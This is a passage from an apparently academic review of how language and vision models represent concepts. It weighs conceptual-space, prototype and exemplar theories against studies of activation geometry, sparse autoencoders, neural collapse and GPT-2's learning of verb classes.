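$$C_k = W_k W_k^{\mathsf T} + \Psi$$

where the columns of W<sub>k</sub> are those directions and Ψ is leftover noise. Any one region is roughly an ellipsoid and therefore convex, but a concept that covers several of them need not be. A researcher could find the regions that contain birds, look for other animals between their centres, and run the rest of the network on activations from the gaps.

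The researcher would have to name the layer and the category before looking at the results. Otherwise a defender of convexity could reply that the model has no concept BIRD at that layer, and that its real concepts are PENGUIN and SONGBIRD, which are both convex.

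## Whether models have quality dimensions, and whether these are straight

Testing a region of activation space for convexity makes sense only if the model has quality dimensions and they are straight in that space. A model might have no dimension for sweetness, or it might have a curved one, in which case the straight line between its activations for a lemon and a cake could pass through activations that the model never produces.

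### Ranking foods by taste

Taste is a good test case because its quality dimensions are well established and each one runs from less to more. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, used 590 foods that twelve trained tasters had scored for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami (savouriness). They gave the language model GPT-3 sentences such as "apple tastes sweet" and ranked the foods by the probability it assigned to the last word. For the largest version of GPT-3, the rank correlation with the tasters was 0.63 for saltiness and 0.55 for sweetness, but only 0.27 for bitterness. It ranked cooked green cabbage 49th for sweetness, compared with 512th for the tasters, and a cracker with Nutella 324th, compared with 5th.

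Some of these mistakes probably come from the readout. The probability of "sweet" after the name of a food depends on how often people write the two together, and people rarely write down what is obvious. DeBERTa, a model at least a hundred times smaller, did better on four of the six dimensions after fine-tuning on lists of everyday properties.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, took the dimensions from activations instead. They put each food into a prompt that asks for a one-word description and kept the activation at the last token. For the sweetness direction, they used the activation for the phrase "a very sweet food", and they scored each food by its dot product with that activation. Researchers often find such a direction by subtracting the average activation of some non-sweet foods from that of some sweet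 ones, but the result may represent yellowness if the only sweet example is a banana.

With Llama 3 8B as its developers released it, this hardly worked. Averaged over the six tastes, it put two foods in the right order 53.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. The activations for general descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those for particular foods. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 123 properties such as "long river", each with seven examples and four properties that the examples lack, such as "short river". With c as the average activation of the seven examples, e(f) as the activation for description f, and f<sub>0</sub> as the right description, the training makes

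$$-\log \frac{e^{\,e(f_0)\cdot c/T}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{\,e(f_k)\cdot c/T}}$$

as small as possible, where T is a constant. This pulls "a long river" towards the average of the Nile, the Amazon and the rest, and pushes "a short river" away from it. Accuracy on taste rose to 72.4 per cent, although the 123 properties were not chosen for taste. Further training on rankings from other senses added almost nothing on average. Saltiness and sweetness came out best, at nearly 80 per cent, and bitterness worst, at about 60.

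The sweetness scores also had a correlation of 0.75 with the tasters' ratings, so they carry some information about how sweet a food is as well as the order. The same method put 75 per cent of pairs in the right order for size and 78 per cent for height. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 got 98 and 97 per cent, so the lower scores may be due to the method or the smaller model more than to a general lack of such dimensions.

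These results show that a little training can line up information about taste along a direction. They don't show that Llama had a sweetness dimension before the training, or that it used one. The method could not have found a curved dimension either, because a dot product measures position along a straight line. And Kumar and colleagues left open whether distances in the six-dimensional taste space predict which foods people find similar, which is what Gärdenfors would need. (Their "prototype" is an extreme case on one dimension, not a typical member as in Rosch's work.)

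### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Kumar and colleagues chose the dimensions in advance. To discover dimensions instead, psychologists show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people may pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine.

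The analysis gives each object i a list of coordinates x<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative, and adjusts the lists until they predict people's choices by the rule

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine at (1, 1), and table at (0, 0). Among tomato, milk and table, the table is the odd one out with probability 0.58. If wine replaces the table, the tomato becomes the odd one out with the same probability. The coordinates stay the same, so a change in people's choices need not mean that their space has changed.

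*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that researchers derived from 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. They include "food-related", "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "long or thin". White, red, black and orange are separate dimensions. The analysis cannot produce the circle of hues that Gärdenfors would expect, because its dimensions have no negative values and it measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their coordinates. If every coordinate were 0 or 1, the dot product would count the features two objects share, which is the first term of Tversky's contrast model. The human dimensions are therefore at least as close to Tversky's features as to quality dimensions.

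For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected about as many choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which received pictures. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number, so the equal count isn't a finding. The dimensions predicted 57 per cent of ChatGPT's other choices and 63 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 64 per cent for people and 33 per cent for guessing.

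The models and people all had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical, and only the models had dimensions for narrower categories such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. The match was therefore best for broad categories and worst for perceptual qualities, which are the core of Gärdenfors's theory. Two other studies found a similar gap. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from Llama 3 70B predicted human odd-one-out choices less well than people predict one another's, and diverged from people on visual dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found the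 poorest match for features related to movement.

The measured similarities also depend on whether they are computed from a model's choices or from its activations. Du and colleagues did both for the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2-VL, and the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the similarities from choices were much closer to human ones (0.70) than those from activations were (0.42). The human-like dimensions in a model's answers may therefore not be the main dimensions of the layer a researcher inspects.

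*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by computing the odd one out directly from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier. This produced 70 dimensions. The best match had a correlation of 0.80 with a human dimension, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. In this case the network's dimensions were more visual than the human ones, most of which concerned what kind of thing an object is.

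Even the good matches were partly misleading. One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but some pictures of animals scored very low on it, and pictures of cages and mesh scored high. The usual checks did not reveal such mismatches, because the pictures that scored highest on a dimension fitted its label, as did artificial pictures generated to score as high as possible. The researchers found the differences only by comparing human and network scores picture by picture.

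*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 image models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most shared ones, which usually stood for concepts such as animals or food. But the dimensions specific to one model explained just as much of the similarity between its representations as the shared ones did. Image models therefore have human-like dimensions alongside equally important ones that people can't interpret.

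### Lines, circles and bowls

The methods so far can return only straight dimensions. To see what shape a dimension has, Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences that differed only in one value, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted these activations along the few directions with the most variation. Temperatures and ages formed lines, and the days of the week formed a circle, as Joshua Engels and colleagues had reported in 2024. Years formed a helix. About 900 colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running in a circle. In every case, nearby activations had similar meanings.

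Steering between temperatures worked as smoothly as steering between days. The researchers averaged the activations for each range of temperatures and moved one sentence's activation in small steps from each average to the next. Words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" became likely in the expected order. This is only weak evidence that the curvature itself matters. Stronger evidence would require showing that moving straight from the coldest average to the hottest works less well.

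### What a curve does to betweenness

The curved shapes support Gärdenfors on one point, because values of a concept that are close in meaning are also close in Llama's activation space. The linear representation hypothesis gives no particular meaning to the distance between two values.

Circular dimensions can make betweenness difficult to define with straight lines. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two days n steps apart is cos(πn/7) from the centre. For Wednesday and Thursday this distance is 0.90, so the midpoint is nearly on the circle. For Monday and Thursday it is 0.22, so the midpoint is close to the centre, where there is no day. A straight line across a circle of hues is different, because the centre of that circle can represent grey.

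Gärdenfors can accept all this, since he gives each dimension its own geometry and already treats hue as a circle. "Between" would then mean between along the curve, but that changes which concepts are convex. For example, WEEKDAY (Monday to Friday) is not convex on the circle if "between" means "on the shortest path", because the shortest path from Friday to Monday goes through Saturday and Sunday. WEEKDAY does pass a test that uses straight lines, but so does any other set of days, even Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because no point on a circle lies inside a polygon formed by other points on it. A researcher who uses straight lines on a curved dimension, instead of the graph measure, can therefore get a perfect but uninformative convexity score.

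The helix for years is harder to reconcile with a quality dimension of time. If one turn takes ten years and the helix rises slowly, 1987 is closer to 1997 than to 1992. Some SAE entries responded to years with a particular last digit, which suggests that the shape partly reflects how people write dates. This shape may help a model predict text, but it doesn't order years as someone thinking about history would.

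### Sums of curved surfaces

A sentence usually involves several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore work with a model of activations in which each one is a sum of points from a few surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here S is the small set of concepts that are present, m<sub>i</sub> is a position on the surface M<sub>i</sub>, such as Tuesday on the circle of days, and f<sub>i</sub> places that surface in activation space. If every surface is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. It also resembles Fel and colleagues' account of DINOv2, except that the parts can be hollow curves instead of filled convex hulls. The formula is offered as an assumption to reason with, not as a claim that networks obey it.

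The surfaces work much like Gärdenfors's domains, since hue and lightness belong to one surface and days to another. But if two surfaces lie in perpendicular parts of the space, the straight-line distance between activations combines differences on them by the Euclidean rule, whereas Gärdenfors expects the city-block rule across domains. A model's readout could still add the differences.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

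What would it take for an SAE to find such a surface? Bhalla and colleagues count a surface as captured if one small, fixed group G of dictionary entries can rebuild every point on it:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in G} z_i(x) D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad |G| \le k$$

The limit k is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the surface, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. They prove that an SAE with low reconstruction error captures the surface if some k entries span that flat space and no two entries of the dictionary overlap by more than

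$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two entries. For a circle the bound is 1/3, so every pair of entries must be at least about 70 degrees apart, which rules out near-duplicates. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder that can use negative weights. An ordinary SAE cannot, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three of its directions.

The three possible outcomes are capture, shattering and dilution. If the days of the week were captured, the same two or three entries would be active for every day, in different proportions. If they were shattered, each day would have its own entry, and no two of these entries would be active together. If they were diluted, there might be twenty entries, with five or six active for any one day and a slightly different set active for the next.

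To see when each outcome occurs, the researchers built artificial data from 48 known surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four surfaces. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. With very few active entries, the SAEs shattered the surfaces across unrelated groups. Capture was best at about four, and larger numbers led to dilution. Four is surprisingly low, because four of these surfaces together need about ten directions on average.

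In Llama, where nobody knows the true surfaces in advance, the SAEs were in the diluted state. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction of a surface even after the number of entries was well above the number of dimensions the surface occupies. Dilution is the worst outcome for interpretability, because no single entry represents a definite part of the concept and the whole concept can't be represented by a small group of entries.

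### Recovering the groups from co-activation

If a concept is spread over many entries, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. An obvious idea is to group entries that point in similar directions, but the two axes of a circle are perpendicular, so this would separate entries that together form one concept. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which entries are active at the same time. They recorded each entry as on (s<sub>i</sub> = 1) or off (s<sub>i</sub> = −1) and fitted the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

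$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number h<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often entry i is on in general. The coupling J<sub>ij</sub> measures how strongly entries i and j affect each other's chances when all the others stay fixed. Given the rest, the odds that entry i is on are

$$\frac{P(s_i=1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = \exp\Big(2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

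so switching on entry j multiplies them by e<sup>4J<sub>ij</sub></sup>. With a coupling of −0.5, the odds fall to about a seventh. A simple correlation could link two entries only because both tend to occur with a third, and holding the others fixed removes such indirect links.

Couplings are positive when a surface is captured, because its entries are on together, and negative when it is shattered, because, for example, Tuesday's entry is off whenever Wednesday's is on. A strong coupling of either sign therefore shows that two entries belong to the same concept, so the method groups entries by the coupling's magnitude. Dilution is the hardest case because it gives a mixture of signs.

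In a small test with nine entries for colours, days and temperatures, two measures separated the three concepts clearly: the couplings, and the chance that one entry is on given that another is. Ordinary correlation and the angle between entries both failed to separate them. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers call the approach a workaround because the groups can only be as clear as the entries the SAE learned.

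### Whether the space holds still

All these shapes come from fixed sentence templates, and the same word may have a different activation in another sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how much context changes a concept's representation in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others, which asked about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general facts. They tested models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

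Let r<sub>0</sub>(a) be the activation for word a in the neutral prompt and φ(a) its movement in another prompt. The difference between two words then becomes

$$r(a)-r(b) = \big[r_0(a)-r_0(b)\big] + \big[\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big]$$

If a prompt moved every word by the same amount in the same direction, the second bracket would be zero and all distances would stay the same. Hu and colleagues found instead that abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and that words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

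They conclude that no single direction dominates, but the movements they measured have a large part in common. The typical movement was 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a space would be about 90 degrees apart. A single direction is therefore a fair first approximation of a prompt's effect, though a sizeable part of that effect depends on the word.

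The remainder follows a pattern that different models share. The researchers predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, weighting each word by how similarly it and the target word moved in a second model. These predictions were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights, which were close to chance. Models also largely agreed on which words are alike within a given prompt, with scores above 0.7 at most depths on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

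Hu and colleagues think this explains how concepts can be both stable and flexible, since their positions can change while the relations among them persist. Their evidence is strong that relations persist across models, but weaker that they persist across prompts within one model, because they mainly compared different models on the same prompt. An older study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), suggests that relations within a model may change with the prompt. It estimated the structure of 30 concepts using different tasks, such as listing features and judging which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and compared the results. According to the summary in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), people's conceptual structures stayed consistent across tasks, while those of language models varied.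 However, the 2023 study used models from 2023 or earlier and measured their answers rather than their activations, so the relations could have persisted in the activations and varied only in how the models turned them into answers.

Gärdenfors's theory allows concepts to move somewhat between contexts, because context can change how much each domain matters. If a prompt about the senses stretched every sensory dimension by a factor g, a concept at position q on such a dimension in a neutral prompt would move by (g − 1)q. Words with strong sensory qualities would then move furthest, in directions predictable from their neutral positions. A researcher could fit the factors on some words and test them on others. If the predictions held, the researcher could map the quality dimensions once, in a neutral prompt, and rescale them for each context. If they failed, the researcher would have to measure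 the dimensions and each concept's boundaries in the same context as the behaviour to be explained.

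## Whether models summarise their categories or store cases

A model might classify a new animal as a bird by comparing it with a summary of birds, as in prototype theory, or with stored examples of individual birds, as in exemplar theories. Either method is compatible with placing robins and penguins sensibly along the model's dimensions. The design of neural networks gives some reason to expect either. A classifier's last layer has one list of weights per category, however many examples it was trained on, whereas a transformer's attention layers can compare a new item with each example in the prompt.

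### How training pulls a category onto its average

The last layer scores category c by w<sub>c</sub>·h + b<sub>c</sub>, so w<sub>c</sub> works as a template for the category. The template need not be an average of the category's members, since it only has to tell them apart from everything else. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that long training brings the two together. They trained 480 image classifiers on seven standard sets of pictures, and kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. Four changes, which they call neural collapse, then appeared together in the last layer:

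- The activations of each category closed in on their mean μ<sub>c</sub>, so the variation within a category shrank towards zero.
- The means moved to equal distances from their common centre and from one another.
- The weights w<sub>c</sub> lined up with the means, apart from their scale.
- The classifier came to choose the category with the nearest mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \;\to\; \arg\min_c\,\|h-\mu_c\|$$

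This looks like strong support for prototypes, but complete collapse would make the two theories impossible to tell apart. If all n training cases of a category sit exactly at μ, the exemplar model's summed similarity for a new item y is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-d(y,x_j)} = n\,e^{-d(y,\mu)}$$

which is the prototype model's similarity multiplied by n. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of training pictures for every category, so n cancels and the two models give identical answers. To find out which one a network follows, a researcher would have to look at an earlier layer, where the members of a category still differ.

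A fully collapsed category would also match a human one poorly, because no training bird would be more typical than another. Every pair of categories would be equally similar, so cats would be no closer to dogs than to trucks. With C categories, the cosine between any two category means, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten categories. Real networks only approach this limit, and new pictures may not cluster as tightly as the training pictures.

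Language models are further from collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treated each possible next token as a category whose members are the contexts that come before it. They trained 230 small models on simple children's stories containing 29,233 different tokens. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions, far too few for all the category means to be equally far apart. Many contexts are also ambiguous. Only about three quarters of the text sequences that begin "Once upon a time" continue with a comma, so that context belongs to several categories and cannot collapse onto all their means at once.

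Larger models with more training had less variation within categories, and their predictions more often matched the category with the nearest mean. But their weights did not line up more closely with the means, so a language model's templates are not simply averages of contexts. The category "contexts that come before the word *bird*" is also different from the category BIRD, so these results are indirect evidence about how a language model represents birds.

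### Attention as a comparison with cases

An attention head returns a weighted average of values, as in DINOv2. It sets the weights by comparing a vector q for the current position, called the query, with a key k<sub>j</sub> for each position it can look at. With m numbers in each query, the weights are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt m}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt m}}$$

If the keys all have the same length, then

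$$q\cdot k_j = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\|q-k_j\|^2$$

so the weight on a case falls exponentially with its squared distance from the query. Now suppose that each key represents an animal in the prompt and each value its label. The output gives every label its share of the total similarity, which is how the exemplar model chooses a category. (Nosofsky's version for separable dimensions uses city-block distance instead, so its similarity falls off with a different shape.)

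Attention makes this kind of retrieval easy, but a network need not use it that way. The values may hold something other than labels. Earlier layers may also have mixed several birds together, so that the head would compare the new animal with something closer to a prototype. Attention retrieves only from the prompt, so the birds in the training data affect the output only through the weights.

### Cases from the prompt, rules from the weights

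Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested whether a transformer generalises differently from information in its context than from information stored in its weights. To illustrate the design, suppose red squares and red circles are both called "dax", and blue circles are called "wug". Someone who has noticed that colour alone predicts the name will call a blue square "wug", but someone who compares it with remembered cases will be torn between the two names, because it shares its shape with the red square and its colour with the blue circle.

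Small transformers trained on artificial stimuli of this kind always followed the rule when they had learned the labels during training. When the labelled examples were in the prompt, however, they chose the two names about equally often, as if they were comparing the new item with each case.

The test contrasts rules with exemplars, but a prototype would give the same answer as a rule. If red is 0 and blue is 1 on one axis, and square is 0 and circle is 1 on the other, then the average dax is at (0, 0.5), the only wug is at (1, 1), and the blue square is at (1, 0). The blue square's squared distance is 1.25 from the average dax and 1 from the wug, so choosing the nearest prototype also gives "wug". The result for weights therefore counts against comparison with individual cases but doesn't show whether the networks had learned a rule or an average.

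Chan and colleagues then gave the prompt version, with words for shapes and colours and nonsense words as labels, to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model tended to generalise by colour anyway, so they compared its answers with a control in which both features predicted the label equally well. It relied on the predictive feature more than it did in the control, so it was partly following a rule. This effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Making the transformers trained on artificial data larger did not make them follow rules more, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains enough rule-like structure for models to learn this behaviour, but that only large models do.

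The later paper *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tested a larger set of concepts and also found that a big model does not simply follow the most similar case. Llama 3 70B received example descriptions paired with words, then had to supply the word for a final description. Some prompts included that same description among the examples, paired with a wrong answer such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. With more correct pairs for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, even though the misleading example still matched the question exactly. The 8-billion-parameter version recovered less well, especially when the wrong answer was a meaningless letter or string.

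An exemplar model with high sensitivity would have kept copying the nearest case in the prompt. The test therefore shows that other information can outweigh that case, but not that the language model had formed a summary of the cases. The language model had already learned the right words in training, and the extra pairs may only have made it clearer that the task was to name the thing described.

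### What a space supports and what a model does

The same study compared prototypes and exemplars. For each description, the researchers took Llama's activation from the second-last layer, just before the model produced the word. They used 962 concepts from 23 categories that people had drawn up, and left out one concept at a time. The prototype method assigned the left-out concept to the category with the nearest average activation. The exemplar method assigned it to the category whose members were most similar to it on average, with similarity falling exponentially with distance.

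The prototype method was right 90.87 per cent of the time and the exemplar method 87.46 per cent, a difference of about 33 concepts. With an older version of the categories, the figures were 92.37 and 88.63 per cent. The researchers tried sensitivities from a millionth to ten thousand and kept the most accurate, which should have helped the exemplar method. The best value was 100, at which a case 0.05 further away counts for about 150 times less. Nearly all the support therefore came from a few close neighbours, and the prototype method may have been more accurate because averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual cases.

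These figures describe the space, because the researchers, not the model, computed the averages and the sums. Llama was asked to name things from their descriptions, not to sort them into categories. A model could store every case and still place animals so that an average separates them well from tools. The researchers note that language models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. The two scores are also close, as they were for Battleday and colleagues' photographs, where both kinds of model did well in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

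### Categories without much typicality

Both theories predict category membership, and both also derive an item's typicality from where it lies. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested membership and typicality separately in more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They digitised ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, including Rosch's from 1975.

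To test membership, they clustered each model's representations of the items with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before any context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters.

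The researchers tested typicality by correlating people's ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlations were mostly below 0.2. The best BERT model reached 0.38 with context-free vectors, while most models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories had even lower correlations with the ratings than the context-free vectors did.

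This is weaker evidence against prototypes than it may seem, because the vector for "bird" is not the average of the vectors for particular birds. People use the word "bird" in different sentences from "robin", and Kumar and colleagues found that general descriptions of foods lay in a different part of Llama's representation space from the foods themselves. A test of prototype theory would use each item's distance from the category's mean, while a test of exemplar theory would use the item's summed similarity to the other members. Shani and colleagues ran neither test, and state that they are not trying to decide between the theories.

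Models match human typicality ratings more closely when they answer in words. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings had an agreement of 0.60 to 0.64 with people's. For older models that judged sentences such as "football is a sport", agreement was only 0.24 to 0.41. These studies used different models and items, but they suggest that a model can recover typicality through its readout even if the distance between two vectors does not show it.

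Pedrotti and colleagues also asked 365 Italian speakers and several models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or hammers. Of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, 82 per cent appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Some of the rest followed the pattern of a real answer, such as a "white Scotch fir", which does not exist, or a candelabrum with 13 arms. A model that only looked up stored cases would not invent new ones. An exemplar theorist could reply that the model builds them by analogy with stored cases, so the inventions rule out only the simplest kind of retrieval.

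### Which verbs GPT-2 tells apart first

The order in which a model learns might reveal more than its final state. If it starts with cases and works out categories from them, differences between individual words should appear before differences between classes of words. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in 450 snapshots of GPT-2 small saved during training.

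They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. For each of 71 verbs, they collected real sentences up to the words "to the" and averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the next word. They then measured how far apart two verbs' distributions P and Q were by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

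$$D(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12\big[H(P)+H(Q)\big]$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common.

A verb counted as showing class-level learning once it was significantly further from verbs of the other class than from verbs of its own. Learning about individual verbs counted as starting when the divergence within a class began to rise. The class difference appeared about 50 training steps earlier. The two changes began together for another pair of classes, reciprocal verbs such as "meet" and verbs such as "spray" and "load", and in tests of transitive verbs and relative clauses, so differences between individual verbs never came first.

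To check whether any learner could have produced this order from the same text, Jian and Manning built a simple model that only counted which words occurred with each verb. In that model, individual verbs diverged before the classes separated, the reverse of the order in GPT-2. They concluded that abstraction drives the way language models learn.

### How a memoriser can seem to learn classes first

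Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* that learners with no abstractions can produce GPT-2's order. They simulated two learners that have no representation of classes and estimate each verb's distribution only from observations of that verb, so nothing they learn about "give" can affect their estimate for "sell".

One of them learns without noise. It begins by treating all V words in its vocabulary as equally likely, and moves smoothly towards each verb's true distribution P<sub>v</sub> as α goes from 0 to 1:

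$$\hat P_v = (1-\alpha)\frac1V + \alpha P_v$$

Across 5,400 runs with different artificial verbs, the classes separated before the individual verbs in 85 per cent of runs and after them in 12 per cent. In the remaining 3 per cent, at least one of the two changes was never detected.

Both differences grow from the start, but the class difference is detected sooner because the two tests use different criteria. The class test requires only that distances between classes be larger than distances within them, however small both are. The test for individual verbs requires the average divergence within a class to pass a fixed value, 0.01 in the simulations. When distributions are nearly uniform, the divergence between them grows roughly with α². Suppose it is α² for two verbs of the same class and 3α² for two verbs of different classes. The between-class divergence is larger as soon as α is above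 zero, so the class test can succeed at once, but the within-class divergence does not reach 0.01 until α is 0.1.

The other learner counts words, as Jian and Manning's baseline did. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of word t as

$$\hat P_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t)+k}{n+kV}$$

where k is an imaginary head start given to every word. With V = 1,000 and k = 0.001, a single observation raises the probability of the observed word from 0.001 to about 0.5. Two verbs that happen to begin with different words then look completely different. With k = 1, the same observation raises it only to 0.002, and chance differences between verbs hardly register.

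| k | Classes separate first | Individual verbs separate first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

The order therefore depends on how strongly a learner reacts to single observations. Jian and Manning's baseline used one value of k, so its failure to match GPT-2 does not rule out memorisers in general. The simulated values do not transfer directly to their baseline, which used real text and a much larger vocabulary. But the objection holds if any memoriser shows GPT-2's order, and many do.

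A learner that blurs its cases together can look as if it has a summary, as with people's early mistakes in Smith and Minda's experiment. Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. Jian and Manning may still be right about it, but the order of learning is not enough to show that they are.

### Pooling that fades with experience

There is direct evidence that GPT-2 blurs cases at first. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) trained it further on a small artificial language. Each string consisted of one of 110 invented words, then X or Y, then A or B. X and Y each made one ending more likely, and so did each invented word.

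After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the effect of X and Y but treated all the strings that shared one of them alike. By the twentieth pass, it told the individual contexts apart. In between, it relied more on the group when a context was rare. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they combine a context's own average a with the group average g by

$$\lambda a + (1-\lambda)g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

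where n is the number of observations, σ² is the variation within the context, and τ² is the variation among contexts. If σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, a context seen once gets a λ of 0.2, while one seen a hundred times gets 0.96. GPT-2 came closest to this pattern at about the eleventh pass, which was also when its predictions best matched the true probabilities. With much more training, the effect of frequency faded, although some influence of the group remained after 50 passes.

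On this evidence, a model might treat a rare bird largely as a generic bird, while relying largely on what it has learned about robins in particular to represent a robin. Neither a single average nor a set of equally detailed cases describes this well. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that pooling doesn't require a separate representation of the group, since it can result from similar items sharing weights.

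They also doubt that the distinction between abstract and item-specific knowledge is well defined for such a network. Part of what a model learns about "give" is that a recipient usually follows, which is also true of "sell", so learning the verb is partly learning the class. The doubt is reasonable for ordinary verbs, but researchers can build data that separates the two kinds of knowledge. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), each training example had a part that followed a common rule and a short random ending that a model could only memorise. With larger training sets, the model fitted the rule-based part before the much shorter ending. A network can therefore learn shared and item-specific patterns at different speeds, at least when the experimenter has defined which is which.

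### Tracing a judgement to its cases

Barsalou argued that behaviour cannot show whether people store cases or summaries. This applies to learning curves too, because they are a form of behaviour. With a model, a researcher can change its training data and see which judgements change.

A fairly simple experiment would test whether GPT-2 learns verbs like the memorisers in Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, which keep every verb separate. Deleting all the sentences with "sell" from the training data could not affect a memoriser's predictions for "give". If GPT-2 were retrained without those sentences and its early predictions for "give" changed by more than they do between ordinary training runs, it would not be a memoriser of that kind. It could still be an exemplar learner in Medin and Schaffer's sense, because in their model any stored case can influence how a similar new item is classified.

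To separate that possibility from an average, the researcher would have to delete single cases, such as one robin, and see whether the effect is concentrated on similar items or spread thinly over the whole category. Retraining a large model for every deletion would be far too expensive. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect from gradients instead. If L(x) is the model's loss on training case x, L(y) its loss on the judgement of interest, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, then giving x slightly more weight changes L(y) in proportion to

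$$-\nabla L(y)^{\mathsf T} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

A few large values, all for cases that resemble y, would suggest that the model stores exemplars, while many small values spread across the category would suggest that it stores a summary. The estimate is rough for deep networks, so researchers would need to check it against the effect of actually deleting some cases. They would also need to test frequent and rare categories separately, because partial pooling could make a model look different on each.

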